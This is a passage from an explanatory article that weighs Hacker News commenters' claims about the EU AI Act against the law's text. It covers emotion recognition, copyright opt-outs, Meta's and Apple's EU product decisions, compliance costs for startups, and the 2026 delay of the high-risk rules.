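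This fairly describes the purpose of the high-risk rules, which, as Meyer notes, cover hiring and public services. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also promises people a right to complain and to receive meaningful explanations. But the Act regulates the quality and supervision of the systems that advise companies, and doesn't forbid a company to turn someone down on a computer's advice. It also doesn't list renting a home among the high-risk uses. The word "only" was also wrong, because the duties on general-purpose models apply whether or not anyone uses the model to make decisions about people.

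Another commenter said that participants who had read the article mostly approved of the law as targeted and "neither vague nor broad", while those who hadn't were reacting to the headline. As evidence of the second group, the commenter quoted two comments. One said that EU legislators were detached from reality and ended with "US innovates, EU regulates". The other called EU technology law "comical", a set of rules that almost nobody follows and that at best costs the largest American companies "a few hours of revenue".

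Neither quoted comment engages with the text, though both writers may have read the article. The remark about fines can at least be checked. The maximum fine for prohibited practices, 7 percent of annual revenue, equals about 26 days of revenue, and the 3 percent maximum for providers of general-purpose models equals about 11 days. Regulators may never impose fines that large. Researchers at CSET would later find many provisions vague even in the finished law, despite the description of it as "neither vague nor broad".

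A trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple made an argument similar to the slogan about innovation. In Meyer's report on the December deal, it predicted "an exodus of European AI companies". But a representative of European AI entrepreneurs told the news site Sifted that the provisions for smaller firms would strengthen startups. Within days of the agreement, Mistral, which had a team of 22, announced a $415 million funding round at a valuation of about $2 billion. Its investors had probably decided before they knew the terms, so the round is weak evidence of the Act's effect, but the prospect of regulation had not deterred them.

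### Police, emotions and copyright

One commenter in the thread was much less afraid of Amazon or Google working out what to sell them than of the police using the same techniques to arrest them. The commenter thought shopping recommendations might even be useful, but expected the police to use AI badly and escape responsibility for the damage.

The Act's categories largely match this ranking. Osborne gives recommender systems as an example of minimal risk, whereas many police uses are high-risk. But rights groups thought the rules for the police had too many exceptions. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objected in December that the EU was legalising live facial recognition in public for the first time, and that police, migration and security agencies would get exemptions from the high-risk rules. After the March vote, Amnesty International accused the EU of putting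 the interests of industry and law enforcement ahead of human rights.

One commenter wanted to use Hume.ai, a service that detects emotions, in an educational prototype. The learner would control the tool, and it would report to no one else. Commenters tried to work out from the legal text whether the Act would allow this. One complained that the Act didn't define emotion recognition and seemed to treat it as limited risk in one place and high risk in another. The same commenter concluded that companies could still make such systems for education, and that only schools and workplaces couldn't use them.

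The final Act defines emotion-recognition systems as those that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, as EPIC (2024) explained in comments to the Dutch data protection authority. Software that guesses a pupil's mood from the meaning of a typed answer therefore seems to fall outside the definition. A legal emotion-recognition system can have both high-risk and transparency duties, so the two risk levels do not contradict each other.

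The conclusion about making and selling these systems was wrong and could have been expensive. The prohibition, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) quotes it, covers both supplying and using AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. A company that sells such a system to schools breaks the law even if no school uses it, unless the system is for medical or safety purposes. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* adds that the Commission interprets "workplace" to include virtual ones.

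The prototype might have been legal. The ban probably wouldn't cover an app that a learner buys and uses at home, outside any school, though the app could still be high-risk. The European Consumer Organisation complained about this gap, since the Act allows emotion recognition in most other settings.

On copyright, a commenter who had searched the text found only one mention of training data, a passage saying that using protected works requires permission unless an exception applies. The commenter thought this merely restated existing law and noted that it pointed to the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which has exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The commenter said that in practice commercial developers would just have to obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's owner doesn't want automated visitors to access, and that all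 the scrapers they knew of already did.

The commenter was right that the Act creates no new rule on whether training on protected works is legal, which depends on the copyright directive. Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations mine works to which they have lawful access, and Article 4 extends this to everyone else unless the owner has opted out. But the search had missed two copyright duties in the final Act that apply even to open-source providers. Providers must have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs, which owners can express through robots.txt or in other ways. They must also publish the training-data summary, which can help authors and publishers find out whether a developer may have used their work.

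## July and August 2024: would the Act hold back European companies?

On July 17, 2024, two weeks before the AI Act entered into force, Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal model, or any later ones, in the EU. Multimodal models work with images, sound and video as well as text. The company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Meta planned to give the model away under an open licence, but European companies would not be able to use it. The announcement seemed to support those who had spent a year predicting that EU law would drive AI out of Europe.

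But Meta's dispute was over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. In May 2024 Meta said it would train models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. By its own account, it sent Europeans more than 2 billion notifications with a way to opt out, and the regulators it had briefed months earlier said little in response. In June it received an order to pause the training, and a couple of weeks later it received dozens of questions from privacy regulators across the region.

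Meta's other decisions that month also point to privacy law. The text-only Llama 3.1 remained available in the EU, as *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* noted. Its largest version was well above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, so a company trying to avoid the Act would have withheld that one first. Meta also suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil after a privacy dispute with regulators, according to Axios' *Tech giants up ante by withholding products from EU* (2024).

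The British case is more ambiguous. Meta planned to launch the multimodal model in the UK, whose data protection law is nearly identical to the GDPR, and said the EU was different because its regulators took much longer to interpret the rules. But the UK also has no AI Act, so someone who wanted to blame the Act could cite the same launch.

Apple had made a similar announcement in June about Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, but it blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest platforms. By August 7 it had partly relented, and Meyer (2024), in *Some European users will get access to Apple Intelligence after all*, reported that a relatively small group of EU customers would get the features. The Centre for European Reform (2025), a think tank, later found that tech firms had often reversed such decisions, or that the delays had mattered little. It said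 the firms were probably cautious because the EU is their largest foreign market.

### The thread of July 26

Nine days after Meta's announcement, Hacker News users discussed an opinion article from the magazine Foreign Policy (item 41081238). Hacker News Recap, an AI-generated podcast about the site's top posts, listed the thread first for that day in *Europe is in danger of regulating its tech market out of existence* (2024). The comments are as long as a novel, at about 460,000 characters.

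Relatively few of them concern the AI Act. Commenters argued about iPhone app stores, cookie banners, targeted advertising, the fall of Nokia and, for a while, small farms. Many wrote about "EU regulation" as if it were a single law, but the disputes they had in mind involved several:

| Law | Whom it binds | Dispute in summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations of any size that handle personal data | Meta's use of posts for training |
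| Digital Markets Act | A handful of very large platforms, called "gatekeepers" | Apple's AI features |
| Competition law | Companies that abuse a dominant position | Nvidia's CUDA, the software for programming its chips |
| AI Act | Providers and users of AI, depending on the risk | None, since no duties applied yet |

Europe's lack of technology giants is also much older than the AI Act. Commenters attributed it instead to cautious investors, a smaller capital market, founders who sell to American buyers, and a "single market" that still has 27 sets of national rules. One person from Berlin's startup scene said they had never heard anyone there complain about the AI Act or the DMA, only about the GDPR's effect on medical work. This is only one person's experience, but it's a useful check because many participants in the discussion were writing about Europe from outside.

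### Why rules might favour large companies

The most developed case against early regulation came from a commenter who had no objection to the DMA, because it targets only potential monopolists. The commenter argued that most rules instead help established companies. A new product does some harm, and people who dislike risk demand a law. Established companies have lawyers who can deal with it, or the law exempts what they already sell. Challengers have neither advantage, so the market stagnates until the next technological leap. With AI, the commenter said, regulators were acting even earlier, before anyone had experienced the benefits or the harm, so "the innovation never happens at all".

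Economists would call the first part of this a fixed-cost argument. Suppose a company must spend €200,000 a year on compliance however much it sells, a figure chosen only for illustration. A startup with €1 million in revenue would spend 20 percent of it on compliance, while a company with €100 billion would spend 0.0002 percent. In practice, a large company has more products to check and so spends more in total, but it is still likely to spend a far smaller share of its revenue.

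The AI Act fits this description in some respects. It has no general exemption for small companies, so a three-person firm selling recruitment software is a provider of a high-risk system, just as Microsoft would be. The remark about exempting existing products also has some basis. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

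The Act does make some allowances for small companies. They can use simplified documentation and get priority access to "regulatory sandboxes", supervised programmes for testing AI before release. Their fines are also capped at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of revenue, while larger companies face the higher of the two. A startup with €2 million in revenue that neglects its duties for high-risk AI can be fined at most €60,000, which is 3 percent of its revenue, instead of €15 million. The lower cap doesn't reduce the cost of complying, though.

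Another commenter replied that most EU regulation of this kind has size limits, and that only six companies in the world counted as gatekeepers. That count was one short for the DMA, because Booking had become the seventh gatekeeper in May. The DMA's thresholds are at least €7.5 billion in annual European turnover or a market value of €75 billion, along with more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.

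A sceptic pointed out that the Commission had designated Apple's iPad software without those user numbers, and asked what would stop it from doing the same to a six-person startup with ten users. The iPad far exceeded the threshold for business users and was close to the one for ordinary users, so its designation is not a precedent for designating such a small company. But the reply didn't address the worry about AI, because the AI Act's duties depend on what a system does or how capable a model is.

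### An estimate and a survey

In late 2023 The Future Society, a think tank that favoured binding rules for foundation models, published an estimate that often comes up in arguments about the cost. It estimated that compliance would add about 1 percent to the cost of developing a foundation model. Even if this is right, it is little help in judging the cost to startups. One percent of a $100 million project is $1 million, which its developer can presumably afford. Most European startups build products on other companies' models, so the cost that matters to them is that of complying with the high-risk rules, which the estimate did not cover.

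The other figure is that 73 percent of investors expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive. It comes from a survey published in December 2022 by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. The survey covered 113 startups but only 15 venture capital firms, so 73 percent means 11 investors. They were judging a draft a year before negotiators agreed on the final content, and they had a financial interest in lighter rules. Their expectations matter because investors act on them, but those expectations don't measure the law's effect.

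In the same survey, about a third of the startups thought their own systems would be high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would be. If the startups were right, the expensive part of the Act would apply to far more of them than its drafters had expected. The final text narrowed the category by excluding some systems that perform only limited or preparatory tasks.

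### Had the harm already happened?

Several commenters rejected the claim that regulators were acting before anyone knew the downside. They mentioned biased software for screening job applicants and a health insurer that had used AI to refuse claims. One cited a Dutch scandal in which, the commenter said, the tax authority's machine learning had uprooted thousands of families. The authority had used a risk-scoring system for childcare benefits that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, and officials wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

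This is good evidence against the claim that nobody had yet seen the harm, at least for high-risk uses such as decisions about jobs and benefits. It supports regulating general-purpose models less strongly, because their most serious risks were still largely predictions in 2024.

Commenters also disagreed about deepfakes. One thought they could devastate democracy. Another answered that the models needed to make them were already public and that hostile governments would ignore EU law. The AI Act's labelling rule can apply to a company that sells image generators or an advertiser that uses one, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service.

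Some commenters suspected that AI companies wanted regulation and had advertised their technology as dangerous to encourage rules that would keep competitors out. Later events give this limited support. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Mistral and some of Europe's largest established firms, such as Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years.

### Ban the result or regulate the method?

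A commenter asked why the EU couldn't simply make racism illegal and fine a company that used AI to discriminate as it would any other company that discriminated. Someone compared this to parking an ambulance at the bottom of a cliff instead of putting a fence at the top. The reply was that a company can get around rules about methods by slightly changing its design, but can't get around a ban on the result that way.

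EU laws already ban discrimination in employment, whether a person or a program rejects the applicant, and the AI Act leaves those laws in place. So the disagreement is over whether they are enough.

They work only if somebody can detect the discrimination, and a rejected applicant sees only one decision. Another commenter noted that even the employer may not have enough data. Suppose screening software passes 10 percent of applicants from one group and 7 percent of equally qualified applicants from another. An employer would need about 1,350 applicants from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. Few small companies have that many, but the software's supplier may have them across all its customers. This is a good argument for making suppliers test their products before sale, as the Act does.

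Commenters in the thread argued at length over a well-known study of American orchestras that had musicians audition behind a screen. One side quoted its conclusion that screens helped women get hired, and the other quoted its caveat that some estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant. If people reading the same published data can't agree on whether there was discrimination, a job applicant with one rejection letter has little chance of proving it.

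Commenters worried about loopholes again in February 2025, when the first prohibitions took effect. In a thread that month, one observed that ordinary software and old statistical techniques could carry out most of the banned practices, and another asked why the law didn't ban those practices regardless of the technology. The Act applies only to "AI systems", which infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. A recital excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people.

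This distinction may leave some harmful systems outside the AI Act. A participant in the July thread had mentioned Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly billed welfare recipients after spreading their annual income evenly over the year. Robodebt did enormous damage but used simple arithmetic, so the Act would probably not have covered it.

Some people in the February thread thought that a language model would also fall outside the definition, because its weights stay fixed after release and the definition mentions systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". But the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, and the Commission's guidelines, published the same month, confirmed that a system can count as AI without adapting.

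### Giving a reason for a refusal

One argument for treating AI differently was that a person who refuses somebody a job can be asked why and held responsible for the answer. Critics replied that people are opaque too, and one had wondered in February whether a black-box system was any less transparent than twelve jurors. Another commenter was more worried about consistency. Different recruiters have different prejudices, but if many employers buy the same software, an applicant it misjudges could be rejected by all of them.

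In the February thread, a commenter proposed a way to explain a refused mortgage. If the system always gives the same answer to the same application, the bank can rerun the application with increasingly higher incomes until the answer changes. It can then tell the applicant that, say, an extra €4,000 a year would have been enough. American lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, and this method would produce one that an applicant could act on.

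Others objected that such an explanation describes the system's cutoff without justifying it. If the model has learned to require a higher income from people with certain postcodes, perhaps as a proxy for ethnicity, the applicant would receive a correct explanation of an unfair rule. Both sides have a point, and the Act deals with the two problems separately. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and the provider has to examine the training data for bias.

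### An AI teacher, and building in Europe

In October 2024 commenters discussed an article about an imaginary startup with an AI tutor. Its author complained that Europe would require "impact assessments, authorized representatives, notified bodies and monitoring" before letting schools try the product. Many commenters found this perfectly sensible for software that children are supposed to trust, and one came away from the article happier about the Act.

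They could also have questioned the list. A notified body is an outside organisation that certifies products, but the Act lets providers of educational AI assess their own systems. Only providers outside the EU need an authorised representative there. Certain users of the system, such as public schools, have to do the impact assessment. The tutor might not be high-risk if it only explained fractions, but it would be if it graded pupils or used their results to steer their learning.

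The most persuasive criticism in that thread was about delay. A commenter who had run a compliance-related startup in the EU said it took months to get a meeting with the responsible authority, whose officials then admitted they didn't know the answer either. A large company can sell other products while it waits, but a startup may run out of money. Another commenter predicted that founders would launch elsewhere and deal with EU law once they had grown.

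The question of why anyone would develop AI in the EU came up again in July 2025, after the publication of a code of practice for general-purpose models. One commenter answered that a European model would comply with EU law from the start, which would be a selling point. Another sarcastically predicted a captive market in which Europeans could use only European models.

Both overlooked that the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American company that wants European customers has to meet the same requirements, so compliance gives a European rival no lasting advantage. As the October commenter had suggested, the disadvantage for European startups is mainly that they have to comply in their first market, while American ones can grow at home before entering the EU.

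A commenter cited Vestas, the Danish wind turbine maker, in response to the claim that no company had ever succeeded by starting with more regulation than its competitors. Vestas benefited from Danish energy policy in the 1980s, but that policy created demand for turbines, whereas the AI Act does not oblige anyone to buy European AI.

### The postponement and the start of enforcement

The companies that asked for a pause got part of what they wanted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, largely because the technical standards behind them were not ready. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026.

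This gives small companies more time, and it supports the complaint that the EU had set deadlines before it could explain what it wanted. It also means that nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk requirements, which are central to the fixed-cost argument. If European startups fell further behind between 2024 and 2026, the cost of meeting those requirements can't have been the reason, though the cost of preparing for them, or investors' fear of them, might have contributed.

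The schedule for the general-purpose AI model rules did not change. The duties began in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to meet them. Models that were on the market before the duties began, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.
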